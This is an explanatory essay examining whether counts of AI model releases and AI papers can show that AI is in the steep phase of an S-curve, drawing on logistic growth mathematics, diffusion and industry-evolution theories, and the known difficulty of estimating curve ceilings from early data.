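# Do the Pace of AI Releases and the Growth of AI Papers Show an S-Curve in Its Steep Phase?

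## What an S-curve is and what its steep phase means

An S-curve is a pattern of growth that starts slowly, becomes steep and then levels off near a ceiling. Epidemics tend to follow it, as does the spread of many new products among their potential users. People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) use the S-curve to describe how far along the field is. Many place AI in the steep middle, and some cite as evidence how fast companies release models and researchers publish papers.

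Gautam Mukunda, in a Bloomberg column reprinted by Advisor Perspectives (2026), describes a technology that only a few specialists used until OpenAI's ChatGPT made it easy to use and demand went "from flat to vertical". Berjikly argues in *Still So Early* that innovation is speeding up and AI is far from a plateau, because the average gap between major releases by three leading companies has shrunk from 51 days in 2023 to 15 days. Ethan Mollick (2026) writes in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* that "We are living in an exponential", which is a stronger claim because an exponential doubles at regular intervals and has no ceiling.

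People have also used the S-curve to argue the opposite. According to an October commentary in Fortune (2024), large language models, the text-producing systems behind ChatGPT, were already "nearing the top of the S-curve" because each new version seemed to add less than the one before. An S-curve is compatible with nearly any opinion about the future of AI, and the disagreement is entirely about where AI sits on the curve.

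Counts of releases and papers could settle whether AI is in the steep phase of an S-curve only if four conditions hold. Some quantity must follow an S-curve, and the people debating the question must mean the same quantity. The counts must move with that quantity's growth, and they must look different in the steep phase than before and after it. Whether the last condition holds is partly a mathematical question.

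### The logistic equation

The standard S-curve is the logistic curve. It follows from the assumption that growth depends both on how much there is already and on how much room remains:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the size of the growing thing at time t, for example the number of people who use a product, and dN/dt is the speed at which it grows. K is the ceiling. The constant r is the proportional growth rate at the start, when N is tiny, and it determines how fast the whole process runs. The bracket is the share of the ceiling that N has not yet reached. While N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As N approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth slows towards zero with it.

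The equation has an exact solution:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

In the solution, e is the constant 2.718… and t₀ is the time when N reaches half the ceiling. Growth is fastest at t₀. The curve bends upwards before t₀ and downwards after it, so mathematicians call t₀ the inflection point. Writers on technology often use the term more loosely. Mukunda, in Advisor Perspectives, uses it for the moment when the S "starts to go vertical", which is the beginning of the steep part. On a logistic curve, the true inflection point comes much later, when half the growth has already happened and the slowdown is about to begin.

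The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst proposed the logistic equation for human populations in a short note in 1838. He returned to it in two longer memoirs, which Bacaër (2011), in *Verhulst and the logistic equation (1838)*, dates to 1845 and 1847. The classic application to a technology is *Hybrid Corn*, by the economist Griliches (1957). He tracked the share of American corn acreage planted with hybrid seed, a higher-yielding seed that breeders make by crossing inbred lines, and fitted a separate logistic curve to each of 31 states and 132 smaller districts.

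Griliches expected an S because seed producers can expand supply exponentially, but farmers plant only so much corn. He treated the curve only as a way to summarize the data, like an average. He described each area with three numbers: when adoption took off, how fast it went and where it stopped. The stopping points varied from 100% of the acreage in Iowa to 53% in Louisiana. He found each stopping point, K, by trying different values until the data points fell on a straight line, which he could do because most of the growth was already in his data.

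### A worked example

If the ceiling K is 100 and r is 1, with time in years, the equation gives a growth speed of 1 × 10 × (1 − 0.1) = 9 units a year when N is 10. The following table shows the same calculation at other levels.

| Level N | Years from the midpoint | Growth per year | Growth as a share of N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.6 | 0.99 | 99% |
| 10 | −2.2 | 9 | 90% |
| 25 | −1.1 | 18.75 | 75% |
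| 50 | 0 | 25 | 50% |
| 75 | +1.1 | 18.75 | 25% |
| 90 | +2.2 | 9 | 10% |
| 99 | +4.6 | 0.99 | 1% |

The first column is a stock, the running total at a point in time, and the third is a flow, the amount added to that total per period. *Feedback in Dynamical Systems*, a teaching chapter on population models, uses the same terms for a population and its growth.

The flow takes each value below its peak of 25 twice. It is 9 units a year both at a tenth of the ceiling, when nearly all the growth is still to come, and at nine tenths, when nearly all of it is over. A single reading of the flow is therefore not enough to locate a technology on its curve. Knowing whether the flow is rising or falling helps more, since it rises before the midpoint and falls after it, but this only shows which half of the curve the technology is in.

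Growth in the table can also be measured in two ways. Absolute growth, in units per year, is fastest at the midpoint. Proportional growth, in per cent per year, is fastest at the very beginning and falls from then on, including during the steep phase. GraphPad, a maker of statistics software, defines the logistic model as one in which the proportional growth rate falls in a straight line as N rises. Between N = 10 and N = 50, growth is therefore speeding up in units per year but slowing down in per cent per year.

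### How long the steep phase lasts

The curve has no natural start or end. Griliches pointed out that a logistic never touches zero and so has no beginning, and he chose to date the start of adoption in each area from the moment it passed 10% of its ceiling. Studies of how technologies spread commonly treat the stretch from 10% to 90% as the period of rapid growth, which is a reasonable meaning for "steep phase". But that range is a convention, and someone who prefers a window from about 21% to 79%, which also has a mathematical rationale, would call a curve at 15% "not yet steep" while agreeing about the data.

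The length of the phase depends only on r. Rearranging the solution gives

ln(N / (K − N)) = r(t − t₀)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 10% of the ceiling the ratio N / (K − N) is 1/9, and at 90% it is 9. The left side therefore rises by ln 9 − ln(1/9) = ln 81, or about 4.4, and the time this takes is about 4.4/r. In Iowa, where Griliches estimated r at 1.02 a year, the formula gives 4.3 years. That fits the record well, since the state went from 6% hybrid seed in 1935 to 90% in 1940. In Tennessee, with an r of 0.34, the same passage took about 13 years on his fitted curve.

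In the steep phase of a logistic curve, N grows from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. This ninefold increase is a little more than three doublings, whereas an exponential that kept the starting rate r would grow 81-fold in the same time. By the midpoint, the proportional growth rate has already fallen to half of r. A long run of doublings at a constant pace is therefore typical of the period before the steep phase, when N is still below a tenth of its ceiling. So "AI is growing exponentially" and "AI is in the steep phase of its S-curve" describe different parts of the curve.

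### Four quantities in one claim

The usual claim about AI conflates at least four quantities that N could stand for: how capable the best models are, how many people use them, how many models companies release per month, and how many papers researchers publish per month. Each could have its own curve, with its own ceiling and midpoint, and some may have no ceiling that matters.

Air travel, an example Mukunda uses in Advisor Perspectives, shows that use of a technology can grow rapidly after its performance, measured here by speed, has nearly stopped improving. Passenger traffic grew by 14% a year for two decades after jet airliners arrived in the late 1950s, almost a fourteenfold rise, yet aircraft today fly barely faster than they did in 1958. Mukunda makes a similar argument about ChatGPT, which he describes as a chat window on top of a modestly upgraded model. He holds that ease of access,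 more than any leap in capability, brought in the users. If he is right, the steep rise in users is poor evidence about the capability curve.

Hybrid corn offers a closer parallel to counting releases, because Griliches also recorded how many producers were competing. In one district of the Iowa Corn Yield Test, a public trial of rival seeds, the number of producers entering hybrid seed rose from five in 1935 to 27 in 1938, 45 in 1940 and a peak of 50 in 1941. On his fitted curve for the state, adoption had passed its midpoint by about 1938 and stood near 96% by 1941. The number of producers thus kept rising for some three years after growth in use had begun to slow. In 1940, that number alone would have suggested that the field was still expanding quickly, although nine tenths of Iowa's corn acreage had already switched to hybrids. This evidence comes from one district of one state, and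 it counts firms rather than products.

Frequent releases do not always look like fast progress to people inside the AI companies either. Berjikly lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the launches that made the pace feel so fast. But when OpenAI released the model, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that recent progress had been "surprisingly slow", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. Pachocki was promising larger gains to come, so he had a reason to play down earlier progress. Both judgements can still be honest, since Berjikly's is about how often models appear and Pachocki's is about how much better they get.

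Adoption and capability also have different ceilings. The number of users cannot exceed the number of people, much as hybrid seed could not spread beyond the land planted with corn. Capability has no such obvious limit. Mukunda argues that it still has one, because extra intelligence helps only so much with many problems, such as forecasting financial markets, but he does not say how high the limit is or when capability will reach it. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on this kind of argument (a sigmoid is any S-shaped curve), accepts that every exponential eventually flattens but argues that this does not show when.

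It also matters whether "AI" means a single technique or a series of them. The investor Tunguz describes progress as a series of S-curves, where a paper introduces a new technique, other researchers quickly improve on it, and the gains then tail off until the next technique arrives. In that case, a surge of papers and models might belong to the steep phase of one technique without showing how far the whole series will go. The series also need not form a larger logistic curve. Griliches noted that a sum of logistic curves is usually not itself logistic, unless the components develop in similar ways.

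### What a rising flow implies

Releases per month and papers per month are flows, and the total numbers of models released and papers published so far are the corresponding stocks. If the total number of AI papers follows a logistic curve, the monthly number rises until the total reaches half its final value, so as long as the monthly number keeps growing, researchers have published less than half of the AI papers they will ever publish.

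Even this conclusion holds only if the total has a ceiling, and there is no strong reason to think it does. A mature science keeps publishing, and if its output settles at a steady rate, as it may, the total rises in a straight line for as long as the field exists. In such a field the monthly number might follow an S-curve instead, and while it is rising it could be anywhere below its ceiling, including late in the curve. Anyone who claims that "AI papers are on an S-curve" therefore has to specify whether they mean the total or the monthly number, because a rising monthly number implies that the midpoint of the total is still ahead, while its own midpoint may be well behind.

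The logistic equation does not link the rate of papers or releases to the capability of models. A company that splits one large release into five small ones multiplies its count by five without improving its best model. The industry's count also rises when new companies join, and Segreto, in *The Release Clock*, attributes most of the recent shortening of the gaps between releases to this kind of change in who is releasing. Counts might still be a useful sign of a technology's stage if, in practice, they tend to rise and fall with it, but the evidence for that would have to come from the history of other technologies.

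### Terms for measuring AI

A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the best performance available when it comes out. Most releases do not qualify. By Mollick's count, twenty models have held the lead since OpenAI's GPT-4, which led the field from early 2023 to early 2024, while 180 models now outperform GPT-4 as it was at its release. A count of releases can therefore differ ninefold depending on which models it includes. A *reasoning model* works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. Early examples are OpenAI's o1 and o3, which do better on complex tasks by using more computing power when they answer. A *preprint* is a paper that its authors post publicly before or without peer review. Much AI research first appears as preprints, so counts of papers often include work that no reviewer has checked.

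A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. No model can score above 100%, so results on any one benchmark must eventually flatten out, even if models keep improving. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model to try to avoid this limit. For a similar index built on one benchmark, Epoch AI uses an item-response model, a statistical method also used in school testing. The method estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together, and it treats the chance of a correct answer as a logistic function of the gap between them. A steady rise in ability therefore produces an S-shaped rise in the score on questions of similar difficulty, even if ability has no ceiling.

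The *time horizon* measures capability as the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The research organisation METR publishes the best-known series. According to Mollick, it rose from about four minutes in 2024 to 17 hours in April 2026, after which METR said that its methods could no longer measure the newest models accurately. How well the figure applies to ordinary work is disputed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's series are 33 times as long as those OpenAI finds in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's.

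An increase from four minutes to 17 hours is a factor of about 250, or eight doublings. The steep phase of a logistic curve has room for little more than three. So if the time horizon, counted in hours, has been following a single logistic curve, about five of the doublings must have happened while it was still below a tenth of its ceiling, even if it has now almost reached that ceiling. Mollick also calls the gains "startlingly regular", and the early part of a logistic curve has a regular doubling time. Taken literally, his exponential would place this measure before the steep phase, with the fastest absolute growth still to come.

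But the shape of the curve depends on the unit. The same record is close to a straight line when plotted as a number of doublings, which is how a logistic curve looks around its midpoint. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) disputes that the growth in hours is exponential. It fits an S-curve to METR's horizons and puts the inflection point on 6 June 2025, but says it is unclear whether progress will level off. That fit dates from February 2026, two months before the 17-hour level that Mollick reports.

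## Why counts of products and papers might show a technology's stage

Researchers in marketing, economics and the history of science have proposed reasons why a technology's stage should show up in things outsiders can count. Their measures range from first-time buyers and market shares to producers, patents and papers, but none was devised with AI model releases in mind. Applying each theory to AI therefore requires an extra assumption, which is sometimes less well supported than the theory itself.

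### First-time buyers and market shares

The marketing scholar Frank Bass explained why sales of a new product rise to a peak and then fall. In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), he assumed that the timing of a person's first purchase depends on how many others have already bought. A textbook chapter, *Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model*, gives the assumption in this form:

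f(t) / (1 − F(t)) = p + qF(t)

F(t) is the share of eventual buyers who have bought by time t, and f(t) is the rate at which that share grows. The left side is the rate at which people who have not yet bought the product are buying it now. The coefficient of innovation, p, covers purchases people make regardless of what others do, for instance because they saw an advertisement. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how strongly earlier buyers draw in later ones. *The Bass Model*, a text on marketing methods, also uses the terms "external influence" for p and "internal influence" for q.

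If m people will eventually buy, sales per period are m(p + qF)(1 − F). The first bracket grows as buyers accumulate, and the second shrinks as fewer people are left to buy. The growth has the larger effect at first and the shrinking later, so sales per period form a bell curve while total sales form an S-curve. If p is zero, this is the logistic equation with q in place of r. If p is positive, sales peak slightly before the midpoint, when F reaches ½ − p/(2q).

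The time from launch to peak is ln(q/p)/(p + q). *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of course notes, gives averages for developed countries of 0.001 for p and 0.51 for q. With these values, the peak comes about 12 years after launch, when almost exactly half of the eventual buyers have bought. A product with a p of 0.03 and a q of 0.38, also within the range of averages in the notes, would peak after six years, when 46% of its eventual buyers have bought.

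Bass tested the model on eleven consumer durables and found that it predicted the height and timing of the sales peak well. But he used historical data, and forecasting is harder while adoption is still under way. According to *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, the model's estimates become stable only after sales have peaked, which is too late to forecast the peak.

Bass's bell describes first-time purchases, so it applies to releases only if companies launch more products when more people are buying for the first time. That is plausible for a company trying to win new customers, but companies also release new versions to keep the customers they have. According to the course notes, the classic model leaves out repeat purchases and successive generations of a product. Releases could therefore stay frequent long after most people who will ever use the technology have started.

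Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, treated a new technology as a replacement for an old one. Their model tracks the new technology's share of the market, f, which cannot exceed 100%. If the share follows a logistic curve with that ceiling, its log-odds, ln(f / (1 − f)), rise in a straight line over time, so a forecaster can extend the line to estimate future shares. If a technology goes from 5% to 10% of its market in one year, its log-odds rise by about 0.75, and at that pace it will reach 50% in roughly three more years. Fisher and Pry reported that the model fitted a wide variety of past substitutions "remarkably well". Forecasters who use it usually assume that a new technology that has taken the first few per cent of its market will eventually replace the old one completely.

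The method is appealing because it does not require an estimate of an unknown ceiling. A raw count of AI papers has no obvious limit, whereas AI's share of all scientific papers cannot exceed 100%. But the share may stop growing far below 100%. If it eventually settled at 20%, a share of 18% would mean that the growth was 90% complete, while a Fisher-Pry line drawn towards 100% would place the field well before its midpoint.

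*Macrodynamics of Technological Change* starts from the Fisher-Pry model and covers markets with more than two competitors, using nuclear energy as its example of a newcomer. In such a market, an established technology's share can peak and decline without ever coming close to 100%. The same could happen to one generation of AI models when the next arrives.

### Designs and producers

James Utterback and William Abernathy studied how companies innovate as an industry matures. At first nobody knows what the product should look like, so companies try rival designs and product innovation is frequent. Eventually one combination of features becomes the standard that buyers expect and producers copy, which economists call the dominant design. Companies then compete more on price and reliability, and they invest in specialised equipment. They shift to process innovation, finding better ways to make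 much the same product. A radically new design would make the equipment worthless, so companies have a reason to avoid one.

The original evidence comes from *A dynamic model of process and product innovation* (Utterback and Abernathy, 1975), which tested whether a firm's pattern of innovation was related to how developed its production process was and to how it chose to compete. The broader account of how whole industries develop rests on historical case studies, whose data are necessarily incomplete.

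If that account is right, new designs are most frequent before the dominant design appears, when output is still small. A burst of new products would then come in the slow early part of the adoption curve, before the steep phase. Whether AI releases are such a burst depends on what companies are releasing. A model built on a new principle is a product innovation. A cheaper version of last month's model also counts as a release, but it is closer to what Utterback and Abernathy meant by process innovation, which becomes more common later.

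In *Time Paths in the Diffusion of Product Innovations* (1982), Michael Gort and Steven Klepper divided the histories of 46 new products into five stages according to how the number of producers was changing. In *The Evolution of Markets and Entry, Exit and Survival of Firms* (1996), Agarwal and Gort applied the same stages to 25 products, which they followed up to 1991 in a directory of American manufacturers. The following table gives their averages. Entry and exit are yearly figures, as a percentage of the number of producers a year earlier. The last column compares the number of producers with the product's average over all stages.

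| Stage | Length in years | Entry | Exit | Relative number of producers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A few producers at most | 9.8 | 39% | 8% | 0.20 |
| 2. Number rises | 13.7 speeding up, then 5.8 slowing down | 21% | 5% | 0.95, then 1.39 |
| 3. Plateau | 6.4 | 6% | 7% | 1.58 |
| 4. Shakeout, when the number falls | 10.1 speeding up, then 7.1 slowing down | 5% | 11% | 1.24, then 0.91 |
| 5. Maturity | 15.0 (to 1991) | 9% | 6% | 1.07 |

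The entry rate is high in stage 1 mostly because there were few producers to begin with. But a market had almost the same number of producers in the first part of stage 2 as in the last part of stage 4. So the number of companies in a market, like the flow on a logistic curve, is similar early and late.

Gort and Klepper attributed the sequence to changes in where useful knowledge comes from. Early on, much of it lies outside the existing producers, and newcomers enter to exploit it. As a market ages, existing producers learn from experience, and newcomers find it harder to catch up. According to Agarwal and Gort, technical change tends to peak twice, in stages 2 and 4. The first peak has more fundamental innovations and more inventors from outside the industry, while the second has more refinements that rivals find hard to copy. If AI releases followed this pattern, there could be two periods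 of frequent innovation, with a shakeout beginning between them.

The rising part of the sequence can be logistic. Gort and Konakayama (1978), in *A Model of Diffusion in the Production of an Innovation*, reasoned that each successful producer makes the market look less risky to others, while each entry leaves one fewer company that might still enter. If exits are a constant share of existing producers, the number of producers follows a logistic curve, by the same mathematics that Griliches used for hybrid corn. They tested a fuller version of the model on six products, including transistors and television sets. The number of existing producers encouraged entry, as they expected, and those producers' accumulated experience discouraged it.

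Later work has largely confirmed the rise and fall. Agarwal (1998), in *Evolutionary trends of industry variables*, collected new data on 31 of the original products and added contact lenses and video cassette recorders. In 25 of these 33 markets, the fitted trend in the number of producers rose and then fell. Most of the exceptions, including ball-point pens and gas turbines, had no peak in the data.

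People can keep taking up a technology during a shakeout. Jovanovic and Tse (2006), in *Creative Destruction in Industries*, point out that an industry's output generally keeps growing while the number of producers falls. In Iowa, however, the number of seed producers was still rising after growth in the use of hybrid corn had begun to slow. The number of producers can therefore peak before or after the midpoint of adoption, so a fall in the number of AI companies would not show that AI had passed that midpoint.

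Jovanovic and Tse also found that shakeouts come sooner where technology improves faster, as measured by how quickly the product's price falls. They argue that producers must periodically replace their equipment, and some leave the market instead. Faster progress makes equipment obsolete earlier, so these exits happen sooner. Other economists have argued that a new technology can favour larger firms, or that large firms gain because they can spread the cost of research over more sales. Any of these mechanisms could produce an early shakeout among AI developers, but the evidence linking faster progress to earlier shakeouts comes from only eight products.

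The number of releases per month can also rise during a shakeout, because it equals the number of companies multiplied by the average number of releases per company. If half of the companies leave and the rest release models three times as often, the count rises by 50%.

### Papers and patents

The best-known argument about papers comes from *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) by the historian of science Derek de Solla Price. Price observed that the number of scientific journals doubles every 10 to 15 years and, as Pendlebury recounts in *Science's Go-Go Growth*, that it had done so since the early 18th century. We would expect such growth if scientists train more scientists and each paper prompts others. Citations fit that account, since Price (1965) found that much citation favours recent papers, with a half-life of two or three years.

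Price then asked how long such growth could last. If the number of scientists kept doubling much faster than the population, there would eventually be more scientists than people. So the exponential had to be the early part of a logistic curve, and science had to approach saturation. *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, an expanded edition of the book, estimates that science grew by five orders of magnitude in three centuries. That is about 17 doublings, and on a single logistic curve all but about the last three would have come before the steep phase.

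More than half a century later, the forecast has not come true for papers. In *The Price of Big Science*, Wagner and Kim find that the number of scientific publications still appears to be growing exponentially. They suggest several causes, including worldwide networks of researchers and a growing number of places to publish. A gap in Price's argument also helps explain why the forecast has not held. The population limits the number of scientists but sets no comparable limit on how many papers each one writes.

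Forecasters have since applied the same idea to single technologies. They search a database for patents or papers about the technology, fit a logistic curve to the running total by year, and divide the current total by the curve's ceiling. The resulting fraction is meant to measure how mature the technology is.

Suppose the running total of patents on a technology was 100 in 2000, 250 in 2005 and 500 in 2010. If the total N follows a logistic curve with ceiling K, the ratio N / (K − N) grows by the same factor in every interval of the same length. A ceiling of 1,000 gives ratios of 1/9, 1/3 and 1, which triple every five years, and no other ceiling gives a constant factor. The technology was therefore 50% mature in 2010, and the forecast is 750 patents by 2015 and 900 by 2020. But if the 2010 total had been 10% higher, at 550, the ceiling would have been 1,750 and the maturity only 31%.

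Even a perfectly fitted curve describes only patenting, which can peak at a different time from the number of producers. Agarwal compared the two counts for each product. Annual patents rose and then fell in 15 of 20 technical products and in 6 of 11 others, though the pattern was statistically weak in several of them. In 11 of the technical products, patents peaked while the number of producers was already shrinking. Nuclear reactors had the most producers 11 years after their introduction and the most patents after 33. For antibiotics, the figures were 20 and 29 years. For rocket engines, patents peaked first, at 9 years, and producers peaked at 27. Patents on photocopying machines had not yet peaked when the data ended.

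These results support the idea that technical activity eventually declines, but they make patents a poor guide to the stage of adoption. Agarwal also notes that patent counts give a trivial invention the same weight as an important one, and that the patent office can grant only as many patents as its staff and budget allow. Counts of papers share the first problem. Counts of preprints largely avoid the second because nobody has to examine the work in depth before it appears. They can therefore rise faster than patent counts when interest surges, but some of the rise may only reflect researchers writing about a subject because others are.

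### Performance, effort and successive curves

In *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986), Richard Foster used an S-curve to plot a technology's performance against effort, such as money or working time, instead of years. Early effort yields little because researchers are still learning and many attempts fail. Once they understand the technology, each unit of effort brings larger gains. The gains shrink again as the technology nears its physical limits.

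Performance can improve steadily over time even while the return on effort falls. If each equal gain takes ten times as much effort as the one before, but effort also grows tenfold every year, performance still improves by the same amount every year. A chart against time shows steady progress, even though the technology is well into the flat upper part of Foster's curve, which plots performance against effort. Counts of papers and releases make the falling return harder to see, because more effort usually produces more of both.

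Foster's other idea was that a technology near its limit is vulnerable to a different one with a higher limit. One of his cases was tyre cord, the reinforcing fibre in tyres, which was made first from cotton, then rayon, then nylon and polyester, each with its own curve. *Innovation Trajectories within the Support of Decisions* (2012) links these successive curves to dominant designs. It describes industries as going through long periods of small improvements, interrupted by upheavals in which a new curve begins.

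Product counts are unreliable when one technology is replacing another. Companies committed to the old technology may be releasing refinements while newcomers experiment with the new one, so the total number of products can be high at the end of one curve and the start of another. If AI is a series of techniques, as Tunguz describes it, such changeovers would be common.

Successive curves also offer a way to defend Price's theory despite his failed forecast. According to a review of his book in The New York Review of Books, when a curve reaches its inflection point, growth may level off or begin to swing wildly, as mineral production has done. It may also "escalate", meaning that a new curve starts from the ceiling of the old one, as with the founding of universities at the end of the Middle Ages. But if a slowdown confirms the S-curve and renewed growth confirms a second S-curve, it is hard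 to say what count of papers would contradict the theory.

Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested the performance curve more directly in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005). They traced 14 technologies in four markets and found that performance typically did not follow a single S-curve. It tended to stay flat for long periods between jumps. A forecaster who mistook the first flat period for the technology's limit would have dismissed the technology too early. The sample is small, but it is enough to show that forecasters should not assume a smooth S-curve.

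A later paper from this line of research, *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, turns the staircase into a forecasting model called SAW, for "step and wait". It reports that SAW predicts better than several traditional methods, including the Bass model. It also finds that the steps become smaller and the waits longer as the number of competitors grows. If this held for AI, new developers would raise the number of releases while advances at the frontier became smaller and rarer.

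### Predictions before and after the midpoint

Under these theories, a high count does not always mean a steep phase. If releases follow first-time purchases, they should be most frequent near the midpoint of adoption. If they are rival designs, they should be most frequent well before it, so a high product count can mean that a technology is still in its early phase. Refinements can keep the count high long afterwards. The table compares the predictions, and "midpoint" there means the midpoint of adoption unless another quantity is named.

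| Theory | Before the midpoint | After the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Bass | Releases rise if they follow first purchases; no prediction for papers | Releases fall if they follow first purchases |
| Fisher and Pry | The new technology's share rises faster and faster; no prediction for the number of releases or papers | The share still rises, but more and more slowly |
| Utterback and Abernathy | New designs are most frequent early, before the steep phase; no prediction for papers | Few new designs, more refinements and process improvements |
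| Gort and Klepper | Producers usually become more numerous, which tends to raise releases | Producers become fewer at some point, sometimes before the midpoint; patents often peak during the decline |
| Price (midpoint of all papers published) | Papers per year rise | Papers per year fall, unless a new curve begins |
| Foster (midpoint of performance) | Each unit of effort brings larger gains; counts depend on total effort | Each unit brings smaller gains; counts can still rise with effort or with a rival technology |
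| Sood and Tellis | No single midpoint; releases can multiply between jumps in performance | The same |

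## Why the position on an S-curve is hard to read from data

A forecaster who has the right quantity to count still has to turn the count into a position on the curve, measured as a fraction of the ceiling. For most technologies, nobody knows the ceiling in advance. Griliches could work out the ceilings for hybrid corn because most of the growth had already happened. When a technology is still growing, the forecaster has to infer the ceiling from the early part of the curve, which the ceiling affects least.

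### Early growth and the ceiling

Suppose two logistic curves both start at 1 with r = 1, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000. The table compares them with an exponential, which has no ceiling.

| Time | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 16.9 | 19.7 | 20.1 |
| 4 | 35.5 | 51.8 | 54.6 |
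| 5 | 60.0 | 129.3 | 148.4 |

At time 2 the curves' levels differ by less than 6%, even though their ceilings differ by a factor of ten. If each reading can be off by 10%, nobody could tell the curves apart. At time 3 the gap is 17%, which a careful observer might notice. By then the curve with the lower ceiling has reached 17% of it and is already in its steep phase, while the other has reached only 2% of its ceiling.

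This comparison also assumes that the observer knows r. In practice the observer has to estimate r from the same data, and a curve with a slightly lower r and a much higher ceiling can have nearly the same values. A curve with a ceiling of 1,000 and an r of 0.95 passes through 2.6, 6.6 and 17.0 at times 1, 2 and 3, each within 5% of the value on the curve whose ceiling is 100.

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, trace the problem to the structure of the equation. While N is far below the ceiling K, the term (1 − N/K) is close to 1 whatever the exact value of K, so early data give a lot of information about the initial growth rate r and almost none about K. After the inflection point, new data help to estimate K but add little about r.

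The difficulty can be worse for S-curves in general. Sandberg and colleagues describe a curve that grows as a pure exponential up to half its ceiling and only then begins to slow. Below that point, such curves with different ceilings are identical, so even unlimited perfect data could not distinguish them. Something similar may happen when a technology spreads. Early figures come only from enthusiasts, and if the majority behaves differently, those figures contain no information about where adoption will stop. Sandberg and colleagues also simulate two epidemics in which a tenth of the population differs from the rest in immunity and incubation period. The infection curves match for 18 days and then diverge sharply.

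The same problem arises in studies of biological growth. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) finds that with data from only the early and middle parts of logistic growth, the range of plausible ceilings is extremely wide. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) shows a case where 22 observations from the first five days are enough to estimate a growth rate but not a maximum size.

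A few data points spread along the whole curve are better than many at one end, according to *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (Cook, 2025). Counting AI papers every week instead of every month would therefore help less than one might hope, because it would add readings without extending the part of the curve they cover.

### The error in a fitted ceiling

To measure how large the error tends to be, the forecaster Theodore Modis and his colleague Alain Debecker fitted about 35,000 logistic curves to data simulated from S-curves under a variety of conditions. According to the rule of thumb in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994), if the data cover at least half of the curve and each reading is accurate to better than 10%, the error in the estimated ceiling will be below 20%, with 90% confidence. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) repeats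 the rule but gives the confidence as 95%.

A 20% error in estimating the ceiling can hide whether a technology has passed the midpoint of its S-curve. If the technology stands at 50 and its ceiling is between 80 and 120, it has covered between 42% and 63% of the distance. Growth may be about to slow down or may have been slowing for some time.

The full study contains look-up tables for other amounts of noise and other portions of the curve. Modis (2024), in *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*, applies them to three series:

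| Series | Share of the curve seen | Error in the ceiling | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US oil from fracking | 30% | ±30% | 95% |
| World energy consumption | 70% | ±14% | 90% |
| US oil from conventional extraction | 85% | ±2.8% | 95% |

The three series differ in noise as well as in coverage, so the table does not isolate the effect of seeing more of the curve. A bigger problem is that the share of the curve seen so far is estimated from the fit. A fit that puts the ceiling too low also overstates how much of the curve the data cover, so the forecaster looks up an error that is too small. The tables are most reliable for people who already have a good estimate of the ceiling.

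Fitted S-curves tend to put the ceiling too low. Modis, who estimated in 2007 that he had fitted 15,000 to 20,000 curves to historical data, writes that a fitted curve flattens "as early and as low" as the procedure allows. To compensate, he usually makes several fits with different weights on the data and keeps the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, although he points out that this was within the expected error.

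Sandberg and colleagues found that when a curve is fitted before its inflection point, the estimated inflection point drifts towards the date of the forecast and the estimated ceiling towards twice the current level. On a logistic curve, these two errors are equivalent because the level at the inflection point is half the ceiling. A fit that places AI at its midpoint today is weak evidence that AI is there, since the method tends to give this result for any curve that has not yet reached its inflection point. They suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth slows abruptly at first and more gently later.

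All of these error estimates also assume that the ceiling stays fixed. Annual US oil production followed the bell-shaped growth rate of a logistic curve until about 2008. By then, according to Modis's fit, producers had extracted 80% of the eventual total. Then fracking, which releases oil from shale by injecting fluid under high pressure, opened up deposits that the old curve did not include. By the end of 2015, fracking supplied more oil than conventional extraction. Modis treats fracking as a separate logistic curve, which is reasonable in hindsight, but a forecaster in 2007 had no data to fit that curve.

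### Four checks on a fitted curve

On a logistic curve, proportional growth falls in a straight line as the level rises, so one way to estimate the ceiling is to plot growth against level and extend the line to where growth would reach zero. Early in the curve, however, the line has hardly begun to fall. At a level of 10, proportional growth is 0.90 per unit of time if the ceiling is 100 and 0.99 if it is 1,000. If each reading has a typical error of 10%, a growth rate calculated from two successive readings has a typical error of about 0.14, which is larger than the 0.09 difference between those rates.

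The line may not be straight either. According to *A General Description of Growth Trends* (2022), most curves of how innovations spread are asymmetric, usually with a longer upper part. On such a curve, proportional growth falls quickly at first and more slowly later, so a straight line drawn through the early points reaches zero too soon. Proportional growth can also fall when there is no ceiling, as it does for the running total of papers in a field that publishes the same number each year.

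Another approach is to wait until the flow falls, since on a logistic curve it falls only after the midpoint. A sustained fall is better evidence than a fitted ceiling, but it arrives late, and an ordinary fluctuation can be mistaken for it. The flow also peaks at half the ceiling only if the curve is symmetric. On the Gompertz curve, a common S-shape with a longer upper part, it peaks at 37% of the ceiling. The flow can also start growing again, as American oil production did after decades of decline.

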